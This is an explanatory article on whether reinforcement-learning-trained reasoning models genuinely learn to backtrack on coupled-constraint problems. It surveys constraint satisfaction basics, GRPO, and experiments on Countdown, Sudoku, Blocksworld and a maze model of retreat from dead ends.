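# Do reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning learn to backtrack on problems with coupled constraints?

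## Coupled constraints, backtracking and greedy choice

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, often runs to thousands of words. In much of it, the model takes a step, rejects it and starts again from somewhere else. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were the early well-known examples. OpenAI and DeepSeek both used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes whatever led to the high scores more likely.

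In a long calculation, reconsidering earlier steps mostly catches slips. It has to do more when constraints are coupled, meaning that they link several choices so that fixing one limits the values the others can take. A choice that looks fine by itself can then ruin the plan several steps later. Itineraries, calendars and logic puzzles often have coupled constraints. A model can handle them by joint search, which means choosing values by their effect on all the constraints together. It can also settle each item by what looks best locally and fix clashes one at a time as they appear. Either method can produce a trace full of "wait" and "let me reconsider", so these phrases alone don't show which one a model has learned.

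### Three meetings in one morning

Computer scientists call such problems constraint satisfaction problems and studied them long before language models existed. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2007) defines a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints, which specify the allowed combinations of values. It gives the example of an exam timetable, where two exams cannot share a slot if they share students. A much smaller timetable is enough to show how backtracking differs from greedy choice.

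Meeting A can be at 9 or 10, meeting B at 10 or 11, and meeting C only at 9. No two may coincide. The variables are A, B and C, the domains are {9, 10}, {10, 11} and {9}, and the constraints are A ≠ B, A ≠ C and B ≠ C. Only four complete plans exist:

| A | B | C | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 9 | A with C |
| 9 | 11 | 9 | A with C |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | A with B |
| 10 | 11 | 9 | none |

A partial assignment is the set of choices made so far, and it is a dead end if it cannot be completed without breaking a constraint. "A at 9" breaks no constraint itself, but it is a dead end because C needs that slot. Dechter (1992), in *Constraint Networks*, reserves the term "dead end" for the later moment when a search reaches a variable with no usable value left. The mistake made at A shows up only at C. With three meetings the two are close together, but in a two-week itinerary a dozen bookings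 may lie between them.

### Four procedures on the same problem

Greedy choice takes the meetings in order and gives each the earliest free slot it can use. A goes to 9 and B to 10, which leaves no slot for C. Greedy choice with patches then puts C at 9 despite the clash with A, and changes one item at a time when it detects a violation. B is the natural meeting to revisit because it was the most recent choice, but moving it to 11 leaves A and C clashing. C cannot move. Moving A to 10 ends its clash with C but creates one with B. Any change to a single meeting leaves exactly one clash, so a patcher that accepts only changes that reduce the number of clashes never reaches the solution, which is two moves away.

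A less careful patcher, which keeps no count and fixes only the clash it found last, might do better. It could move A to 10, find the clash with B, move B to 11 and finish. But it could also move A to 10, move it back to 9, and repeat those two moves forever.

Backtracking means returning from a dead end to an earlier choice, undoing it and what followed from it, and trying another value. In its standard form, chronological backtracking, the search always returns to the latest choice first. On the three meetings it goes as follows:

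1. It sets A to 9 and B to 10, tests C at 9, and fails.
2. It returns to B and moves it to 11. C at 9 fails again, for the same reason as before.
3. B has no values left, so the search returns to A, drops 9 and tries 10.
4. B at 10 now clashes with A, B at 11 does not, and C fits at 9.

That takes nine tests of a value. The second step is wasted, because B had no part in the clash. A variant called backjumping returns directly to the choice responsible for the failure, which saves two of the nine tests here and far more on large problems. Backtracking is a systematic search, and as Rossi and colleagues point out, a systematic search finds a solution if one exists and can also prove that none does. None of the patchers can guarantee this. But backtracking can take a long time. Constraint satisfaction is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only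 polynomially with its size.

Repair methods instead start from a complete plan that contains mistakes. The classic rule, from *Minimizing Conflicts* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1992), is to pick a variable that is in conflict, give it the value that leaves the fewest conflicts, and break ties at random. The greedy plan has A at 9, B at 10 and C at 9. If the rule picks A, both of A's values produce one clash, so the choice between them is random. Moving A to 10 removes the clash with C but creates one with B. If the rule then picks B, moving B to 11 leaves no clashes. The plan has passed through a state that was no better than the one before, which the strict patcher does not allow. If the rule picks at random among the conflicting meetings, it needs eight picks on average, although two can be enough. Other repair methods also accept moves that make the plan worse for a while. One of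 these, tabu search, keeps a list of recent states to avoid going round in circles.

The last procedure, constraint propagation, involves no guessing. It repeatedly removes values that the constraints rule out, until no more can be removed. C can only be at 9, so A can't be at 9 and must be at 10. B then can't be at 10 and must be at 11. This solves the problem in two deductions, without backtracking.

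Propagation does not always get this far. Suppose that all three meetings could be at 9 or at 10. Three meetings cannot fit into two slots, but checking one pair at a time does not reveal this, because any two of them can go in different slots. A rule that treats "all different" as a single constraint over the three meetings detects the problem immediately. In harder cases, even such rules leave several values open, and the solver has to guess. Practical solvers therefore use backtracking search and propagate after every guess.

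### What a correct answer leaves open

The final answer is therefore weak evidence of how a solver found it. Backtracking, repair and propagation all put A at 10, B at 11 and C at 9. Greedy choice does too if it happens to start with C, because C takes 9, A takes the next free slot, 10, and B takes 11. Dechter describes a family of ordering rules based on this idea, that tightly constrained variables should come first. A solver that orders variables well may rarely reach a dead end. Even random choice produces a correct plan one time in four. Planning a trip correctly therefore does not show that a model can backtrack, and a benchmark of trips may contain many that do not require it.

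Repairing a finished plan can itself be joint search. The repair rule of Minton and colleagues checks each new value against every other variable in the plan, and on some problems it beats backtracking by a wide margin. They tested it on the puzzle of placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that no two attack each other. Their program needed about 50 repairs whether n was ten or a million, while a standard backtracking program finished only 13% of its runs at n = 1,000 within the allowed number of moves. They attribute this to the information that a complete plan, even a faulty one, carries about later choices and that a partial assignment lacks. The method came out of work on scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope.

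Repair did badly on graph colouring, where neighbouring points of a network must get different colours, when the network was sparse. Its chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the network grew, and a simple backtracking algorithm outperformed it. Minton and colleagues also built a hybrid that backtracks through the space of possible repairs, so it is hard to treat the two methods as opposites.

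The distinction between repair and greedy patching is also unclear. A patcher that counts every clash before each move has the same information as the min-conflicts rule, but it still fails on the three meetings because it cannot accept a move that brings no immediate gain. A patcher that counts carelessly may succeed by luck. The useful test for a language model is how it responds when fixing one clash creates another. A joint searcher follows the consequences, in this case to B, whereas a patcher tends to stop, undo the fix or overlook the new clash.

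### Where the long traces come from

Ordinary text contains little backtracking. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that written solutions to hard problems leave out the search that produced them. They cite a 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved, although its solution fits into a few sentences. Most contestants would have tried standard tools that don't work on the problem, and the published solution shows none of those attempts. A model trained to imitate such texts learns what a finished solution looks like but gets few examples of abandoning a failed approach.

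OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reports that reinforcement learning on the chain of thought taught o1 to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The announcement describes the training only in general terms.

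DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. To make the first, R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without the usual supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. The reward had two parts. One checked whether the final answer was correct, by comparing it with a known result or running code against tests. The other checked only that the model had put its reasoning and answer between the required markers. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew steadily longer.

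A signal that depends on whether the final answer is correct, and not on the steps, is an outcome reward. To turn it into a training signal DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of answers to the same question, 16 of them in R1-Zero's case, and compares each with the others. If the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

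$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, while further terms keep each update small and hold the model near a reference copy. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about +3.9. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers who use GRPO often sample far more answers per question than they would with other methods, because an answer's advantage is purely relative to the other answers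 to the same question.

When a model in training is given the three meetings, a trace that puts A at 9, runs into a conflict, returns to A and finishes correctly gets a reward of 1. A trace that starts with C and never errs also gets 1, as does a lucky guess. A plan with one clash gets 0, as does nonsense. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a formula in which every token (word or word fragment) of an answer receives the same advantage, so training on the successful trace reinforces the bad first choice along with the retreat from it. Outcome reward can favour backtracking only indirectly, when traces that contain it end in correct answers more often than the other traces sampled with them. There may be no such difference on problems that can be solved by propagation or a good order.

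Backtracking is harder to attribute to reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1 than in R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the work, describes a training pipeline that begins with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking and later mixes more supervised fine-tuning with more reinforcement learning. When R1 writes that it should reconsider, it may have learned the phrase from the reward or from the examples, and we can't tell which from its traces alone.

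### Why "wait" is not yet backtracking

The best-known evidence for learned self-correction comes from R1-Zero. DeepSeek reports that the model's use of the word "wait" increased suddenly during training, and calls this an "aha moment". In the printed passage, the model is solving the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. It squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and gets a quartic equation. Then it writes "Wait, wait", returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The passage ends as the model considers squaring a second time. Up to that point, it has repeated its earlier steps without changing any of them.

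Backtracking requires the model to return to an earlier choice, withdraw it together with whatever depended on it, and try a different value. Checking one's work is useful but doesn't do this, though the full trace may well have gone on to something new. In the meeting problem, a trace could contain "wait" and then confirm that A at 9 and B at 10 do not clash, which is correct but doesn't help solve the problem. It could also contain "wait" and then move B to 11, which changes the wrong choice. To get out of the dead end, the model has to reconsider A's time, and it can do that without ever writing "wait". Counting "wait" therefore measures how often the model uses the word, which may or may not go with search.

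Xiang and colleagues interpret the behaviour of o1 and R1 as consistent with search inside the trace. That is fair, but the behaviour does not establish that the models search, because greedy choice with frequent patches would also produce long traces with many reversals.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have tried to distinguish between the two interpretations by measuring accuracy as coupling increases, examining the structure of traces, deleting parts of traces, and training models under controlled conditions.

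Measuring how accuracy changes with coupling requires a scale for how much search a problem needs. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) provides one for logic puzzles by counting how often a standard solver hits a contradiction and has to back up. Puzzles with a count of zero can typically be solved by step-by-step deduction, while high counts mean extensive backtracking. A model that only deduces and patches should do well when the count is low, and its accuracy should collapse as the count rises. But a model that does backtrack would also fail at high counts if its text budget were limited, so a drop in accuracy shows where a model starts to fail without identifying the cause.

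The structure of a trace is more direct evidence of backtracking. A researcher can record each return to an earlier choice, which choice it was, and whether its value changed. This requires the full trace, but OpenAI chose to show o1's users only a summary written by the model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the raw text available for monitoring. A summary may omit the failed attempts that researchers need to see. Studies of traces therefore rely mostly on open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run. Their findings may not apply to closed models, which may search better or differently.

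Even when a trace is complete, the model may reach its answer by means other than the written reasoning. Researchers can test this by deleting the passage in which the model rejects A at 9 and letting it finish from what remains. If it reaches the right plan just as often, the written backtracking contributed little. If accuracy drops, the passage mattered, though some of the drop may occur because the edited trace is unlike the text the model was trained on.

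Controlled training gives the strongest evidence about causes, since the experimenter decides what the model sees and what earns a reward. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained small models either on written-out searches, including dead ends, or on correct solutions alone. With equal compute, the models trained on searches did better at Sudoku but worse at the number game Countdown than the models trained on solutions alone, which made several independent attempts at each problem. Such control limits scale, and these models had only 17 million and 38 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of R1.

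## Countdown and Sudoku: what reinforcement learning adds

Three research groups published controlled training experiments on backtracking in 2025. All three used the number game Countdown, and two also used Sudoku. The choice of puzzle limits what the results can show, because a solver can do well at Countdown by starting over whenever it fails, but not at hard Sudoku puzzles.

### Two search trees

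In Countdown, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a few given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Each move replaces two numbers with one, so a game with four numbers ends after three moves. The first move has 24 options (six pairs times four operations), the second has 12 and the third has 4, so there are 1,152 paths.

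Some first moves are dead ends. After 30 + 4 = 34, no combination of 34, 25 and 3 makes 32, although 34 looks promising because it is close to 32. The player finds this out only by trying the remaining moves, but abandoning the whole attempt wastes at most three moves.

In Sudoku, every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Qin and colleagues used hard boards with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, and estimated that the search tree was 50 to 60 moves deep. Each digit affects 20 other cells: eight in its row, eight in its column and four more in its box. A wrong digit can go dozens of moves before it causes a contradiction. Countdown's constraints are much less tightly coupled, because its moves affect one another only by using up shared numbers and by having to reach the same final target.

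Starting over is also less efficient on problems that require more moves. A solver that gets each move right 95% of the time and never revises anything will complete three moves without error 86% of the time, but 55 moves only 6% of the time. On Countdown, a few independent attempts can therefore substitute for backtracking with little extra compute, whereas restarting a Sudoku throws away dozens of correct digits along with the wrong one.

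The depth of the Sudoku tree overstates the amount of guessing, since constraint propagation leaves many cells with only one possible digit. The program that produced Qin and colleagues' training searches applied seven standard human techniques for eliminating digits before each guess. A Sudoku score therefore measures propagation as well as backtracking.

### The same reward, two different results

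Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each with about three billion parameters, on Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same reward and 250 steps of PPO. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

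To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for four behaviours in the traces: verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (explicitly dropping an approach after noticing an error), subgoal setting (dividing the problem into smaller steps) and backward chaining (working from the target towards the given numbers, for instance by looking for the target's factors). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the four behaviours overall than the smaller Llama, but still little backtracking.

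Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone proves little. Gandhi and colleagues got better evidence by changing Llama. They first fine-tuned it on Countdown traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet demonstrated chosen behaviours, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama primed with backtracking examples matched or overtook Qwen. Two control versions stayed at 30–35%. One was primed with examples that had empty reasoning, and the other with examples padded with placeholder text to the length of the real ones, so longer output alone did not help.

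They also primed Llama with traces that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, this version did as well as the one primed with correct solutions. Llama seems to have learned from the examples to try, check and try again, and was then rewarded for the attempts that worked. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

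All of these examples came from Countdown, so they might have only taught Llama the game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore used OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, where they found that backtracking and verification were rare. They selected documents that contained the four behaviours, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama then improved at Countdown about as much as Qwen had. A control version trained on the same amount of mathematics with few of these behaviours improved little.

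The experiments provide good evidence that a model's starting habits cause the difference, but weaker evidence about which habit matters. Every priming set that demonstrated any behaviour included backtracking, so the experiments can't show whether verification alone would have been enough. The definition of backtracking is also broad. It covers any explicit change of approach, including starting over, which on Countdown works nearly as well as returning to a particular earlier choice. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failures and tried one expression after another until one worked. This is a kind of search, but it need not involve returning to an earlier choice, and a classifier that detects phrases such as "this won't work" would partly miss it.

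### Outdoing the search it imitated

Gandhi and colleagues started from models trained on much of the web, so it is hard to say what examples of search were already in their training data. Qin and colleagues trained their models from scratch. For Countdown, they wrote a depth-first search, which backtracks chronologically, as in the example of the three meetings. To save time, the program abandoned a branch if the sum of the remaining numbers was too far from the target. This rule sometimes cuts off the only solution, and the search solved 57% of 500,000 puzzles.

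The backtracking model learned from these searches, and the direct model only from the solution paths of the 285,000 puzzles that the search had solved. Qin and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved by the direct model if any of its independent attempts was correct. This is fair for puzzles, where a program can check an answer instantly, but would not suit a task without a reliable checker.

Qin and colleagues suspected that the backtracking model did better than the direct model on Sudoku but worse on Countdown because of the games' depth, and tested this by changing the depth of both. They made Countdown deeper by stacking two games, so that the first four numbers had to produce a given intermediate number before the player could go on to the final target. The direct model's lead shrank and in some comparisons disappeared. They then made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The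 larger backtracking model's lead shrank too, but the result for the smaller model was unclear. Since filling in cells also makes a board easier and leaves fewer open constraints, the test can't separate the effect of depth from that of coupling.

Because it learned by imitation, the backtracking model copied the search's inefficiencies. Making it larger did not help on Countdown, where it was already close to the 57% that its training data allowed. It also wrote out more steps than it needed. A variant trained on traces that left out the last step of each branch did about as well as the direct model, which suggests that a model can look one move ahead without writing that move down.

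Qin and colleagues then continued training both Countdown models with GRPO on the same puzzles. Before this stage, the backtracking model solved 102 of 200 test puzzles (51%) within 4,096 tokens. Afterwards, it solved nearly 70%, compared with 57% for the search it had learned from. With 200 puzzles, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

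To find out whether the model still searched in the same way, they counted its mistakes on each puzzle, meaning the wrong endpoints that it visited before the solution. For a given mistake limit, they took the set of puzzles that the original search solved and the set that the model solved, and compared the two with the Jaccard index:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is the number of puzzles in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the search solves 40 puzzles within five mistakes, the model solves 50, and both solve 30 of the same puzzles, then 60 puzzles are in at least one set and the index is 30/60, or 0.5. It ranges from 0 for sets with no puzzles in common to 1 for identical sets. The index was high before GRPO and fell afterwards, and Qin and colleagues conclude that the model had discovered new search strategies.

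That may be right, but the index compares which puzzles were solved within a mistake limit and doesn't directly measure the steps. It would also fall if the model backtracked exactly as before but tried better branches first. The model could also pass 57% without a new way of backtracking, because if it stopped abandoning branches too early, it could solve puzzles that the original program missed. Separating these explanations would require comparing the order of moves in the traces before and after training.

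GRPO affected the direct model differently. The model's accuracy with a single attempt rose to just over 40%, but the puzzles it now solved on the first try were ones it had already solved at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO. Its answers also became more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

Qin and colleagues showed that training with GRPO can improve a written search on Countdown, the shallower game, where backtracking had been the worse strategy before training. They did not test whether it would do the same on Sudoku, where the constraints are far more tightly coupled.

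### How many wrong turns to teach

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, applied reinforcement learning to Sudoku. Without special preparation, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct never solved a board. The reward was 0.1 for the correct format and 0.9 for a correct answer, and the average stayed at 0.1 because the model learned only the format. None of its sampled answers were correct, so training had no correct solutions to reinforce. The trained model wrote about 450 tokens per puzzle, whereas a written-out solution took about 4,700, so it was not even attempting the kind of working that a full solution needs.

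On Countdown, the same procedure raised accuracy from 0.4% to 47.9%, and the traces did contain retries. Cai and colleagues call these "lazy" because the model usually restarted the whole calculation instead of finding the faulty step. In one printed trace, the target is 194 and the numbers are 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8. The model makes seven attempts, each from scratch. One reaches 195 and then 193, and the model discards it. Two others repeat sums the model has already tried, which a search that kept track of its choices would not do. The model never uses division, although 45 × (8 ÷ 2) + 14 is 194 and the rules allow a player to leave a number out.

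To teach something more systematic, Cai and colleagues used a solver to write Countdown and Sudoku examples with a set number of backtracks. In one example with a target of 124, the first two steps give 200 and the third gives 153. The working then returns to 200 and subtracts 76 to reach the target. This is backtracking in the strict sense, because one choice changes and the earlier ones stay. They fine-tuned models on such examples as a warm-up, then applied reinforcement learning. For comparison, they used an easier task, ARC-1D, in which the model has to find the rule that transforms one row of coloured cells into another. The table gives accuracy in per cent after both stages.

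| Task | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
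| | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

The best number of backtracks in the warm-up was zero for ARC-1D, one for Countdown, and five or ten for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the warm-up. The Countdown result has the strongest support because it holds for all three models and for the newer Qwen3.5-2B. That model scored 47.6% with one backtrack and at most 35.2% with any other number.

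The Sudoku figures are less reliable. Qwen2.5-3B scores 14.4%, 0%, 28.9% and 0% as the number of backtracks rises. This looks more like collapsed training runs than a smooth effect of backtracking, and Cai and colleagues describe some settings as unstable. For Llama, the difference between five and ten backtracks is under two percentage points. But for all three models, the five-backtrack version beat the zero-backtrack version by at least 14 points. That is decent evidence that examples of backtracking help on a coupled problem, beyond whatever the models learn from seeing digits eliminated and filled in.

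On Countdown, the smaller Qwen model did worse after a warm-up on clean solutions (38.9%) than with no warm-up (47.9%). The clean examples may have trained away the model's crude retries. Similarly, Qwen stopped exploring the four behaviours when Gandhi and colleagues primed it with empty reasoning.

Cai and colleagues also shuffled their best examples, so that each puzzle came with the working for a different one. The examples still contained all the sentences about going back, but reinforcement learning then achieved almost nothing. One of the resulting models had learned the language of backtracking but not how to use it to solve the puzzle. It writes that it has the wrong result and must return to step 2, recalculates, declares success, and then gives an answer unrelated to its calculation. As in Gandhi and colleagues' study, examples with wrong answers did much less damage, provided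 the working belonged to the right puzzle.

Unlike in real search, the solver that made these examples already had the solution when it inserted each wrong turn, so every retreat leads straight back to the correct path. A model partway through a Sudoku has no solution to show which earlier digit is wrong, so it may have to undo several and fail again before it reaches that one.

### Noticing a dead end and leaving it

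In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a special token to teach models when to backtrack and where to return to. Half of their training data consisted of correct Countdown solutions. The other half contained the beginning of a correct solution, a wrong step, and then the backtracking token. They excluded the wrong step from the training objective so that the model learned to react to errors without learning to make them. They did this training with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

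At test time, an outside program ran the search. It sampled up to 32 continuations, and when the model produced the token, the program could remove the last step and sample again. Llama-3.2-1B solved 73.5% of puzzles this way, compared with 28.6% for a version trained only on correct solutions that answered once. With the same sampling but no steps back, Llama-3.2-1B still solved 70.7%, so most of the gain came from generating many candidates and using the token to filter out the bad ones. Allowing more than one step back added little, because the new continuations tended to resemble each other.

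Their training data helps explain this. Only a fifth of the wrong steps were legal moves that led away from the solution. The rest contained arithmetic errors or used numbers the player did not have. A model can detect these mistakes by checking a single line, without considering how one choice limits the others.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) also found that a model can solve more problems without backtracking well. It used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, to test a training method that includes failed branches. The trained model solved 50.4% of problems, against 29.4% for a model trained only on correct plans, and it backtracked four or five times per problem, while the other model almost never did. But only 14.4% of its backtracks were graded "perfect", the top grade. To backtrack in Sudoku, the solver must also remember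 what the board looked like before the bad choice. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a released reasoning model that lost track of its cells at that point.

### Does the reward create search or strengthen it?

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful traces. The argument follows from the method, since a model that never backtracks can never earn a reward for doing so. Llama's plateau on Countdown fits this reading, as does the complete failure on Sudoku in Cai and colleagues' study. So does Qin and colleagues' direct model, which became reliable on puzzles that it could already solve by luck. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports it. In that study, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on answers that a program can check, changed which answers the models gave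 but did not reshape how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

Others hold that the reward can produce new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training. In the same runs, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, which can hide the gains in an overall score. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proved that a transformer can learn a search procedure from a reward given only at the end.

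Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested for new combinations on Countdown. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers, leaving out every puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C. The trained model still used the missing pattern correctly. It also solved larger puzzles than it had trained on. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, it found at least one correct answer for about 70% of five-number puzzles and over 40% of six-number ones. The starting model could already write expressions of the missing kind, but it almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them. Training taught it when to use them. Whether that counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition, and Park and colleagues say their findings are compatible with either answer.

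*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that accounts for much of the evidence on both sides. The chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right, so it shrinks exponentially with length. On a Sudoku with 55 empty cells, a model that fills each cell correctly 85% of the time will complete the board about once in 7,600 attempts, so 256 attempts will nearly always fail. If training raises the rate per cell to 95%, the model will complete the board in 6% of attempts. It can now solve a board that was apparently impossible, although it has learned no new kind of step. Going from no successes to some on a problem is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning created a new strategy.

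The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning amplifies a model's existing tendency to backtrack. In every 2025 experiment where it produced good search, the model already had some tendency to retry, either from pretraining or from examples. Qin and colleagues' backtracking model comes closest to an exception because it outdid the search it had imitated, but reinforcement learning was improving a skill the model had already learned through supervised training on hundreds of thousands of written searches. The gains can still be large, since small improvements in when to retreat and what to try next can add up to a much better search.

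### Sudoku with a reward for every move

Whether pure reinforcement learning fails on Sudoku depends on the model and the set-up. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a newer model that already wrote reasoning traces, on 9×9 boards with 40 empty cells. The model filled one cell per turn. With an outcome reward alone, GRPO raised the model's success rate from 0% to 29.0%.

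The untrained model succeeded in none of 500 test games, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, one or two of the 256 games in each training update would have succeeded, which is enough for GRPO to start from. The starting rate may have been lower, but it is at least as plausible that training amplified a rare success as that it created a new skill.

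Yuan and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a reward for each move. A solver gave +1 for a correct digit in a cell with the fewest possible values, 0 for any other correct digit and −1 for a wrong one. Success rose to 80.6%. The two methods used different amounts of computation, but the gap in success is very large.

The winning method rewards constraint propagation and a good order of choices, following the old rule of starting with the most tightly constrained variables. This teaches the model to avoid dead ends, but the method doesn't reward getting out of them. At each turn, the model also saw only the current board and no record of its earlier moves, so it could not return to its latest choice as a backtracking search does. It may have tried out several digits in its reasoning before each move, but that reasoning did not affect the reward. The best Sudoku score in these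 studies is therefore evidence that a model can learn to handle coupled constraints, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can backtrack.

### When the puzzles get harder

Park and colleagues found that some Countdown solutions were harder to learn than others of the same length. In A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the model has to write "A ÷" before it has worked out the bracket, so whether the first choice makes sense depends on later ones. Their smallest model was correct 61% of the time when it produced a division with one number on the left and three on the right, and 77% of the time when it produced one with three on the left and one on the right. The gap narrowed to three percentage points in the largest model. A comparison model trained on example solutions learned the patterns in a different order, so Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to reinforcement learning rather than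 to the game. With an outcome reward, models seem to learn solutions they can build piece by piece sooner than solutions that require them to look ahead.

A strategy that works in training may also disappear on harder puzzles. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, along with an output, and asked for several inputs that produce that output. The model could work backwards through the function and consider separate cases only where necessary, which resembles constraint propagation with an occasional guess. It could instead propose all the digits at once and check them.

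After training with an outcome reward, the model worked backwards in 85% of its traces on functions it had not seen, and its accuracy was about 90%. On three harder sets of puzzles, it worked backwards in less than half of its traces. It guessed whole strings instead, often until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy fell to 6% on functions that changed the length of the string.

Pang and Wang then trained a second model on a mixture in which half of the puzzles had exactly one solution. These puzzles were not clearly harder, and they were less like the final test, which asked for several solutions. Yet on the harder sets, the second model worked backwards almost twice as often and was much more accurate. The two models had scored about the same on the familiar puzzles, so those scores did not predict which one would fall back on guessing.

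## Pathfinding with dead ends: when reward teaches retreat

The Countdown and Sudoku experiments show that reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking, but they don't show how a reward for the final answer affects the step at which a model turns back. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) study this effect in a maze simple enough to allow proofs. They show that a model trained to imitate perfect solutions never learns to retreat from a dead end, whereas a model trained with a reward does. The gap between the two models' search times grows exponentially with the length of the maze's branches.

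### A maze with one real decision

Wei and Kim treat a chain of thought as a walk through the maze. The walk starts at a source and comes to a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ "diamonds", each made of two points joined by $L$ parallel edges. A single edge connects each diamond to the next, and another leads from the last diamond to a leaf, where the branch ends. One leaf is the target. The parallel edges of a diamond all lead to the same point, so the only choice that matters is which branch to enter at the fork.

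The walker is far simpler than a language model. It is a table that gives, for each edge and direction of travel, the probability of every possible next edge. The walker therefore has no record of its earlier steps, and it behaves the same way whichever leaf is the target. After pretraining, all edges at a point are equally likely, including the one the walker has just used. With $L = 5$, a walker that has just crossed a diamond toward the leaf has one edge ahead and five behind, so it keeps going with probability 1/6.

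### Why shortest paths don't show the way back

Wei and Kim first use supervised fine-tuning on shortest paths from the source to the leaves. Every step in these examples leads forward, and training pushes the probability of continuing forward close to 1. No example contains a walker heading back towards the fork, so the table's entries for that situation never change. At the far side of a diamond, five edges lead towards the fork and one leads back to the leaf, so the walker continues its retreat with probability 5/6. At the near side, only one edge leads towards the fork and five lead back into the diamond, so the probability of continuing the retreat is 1/6.

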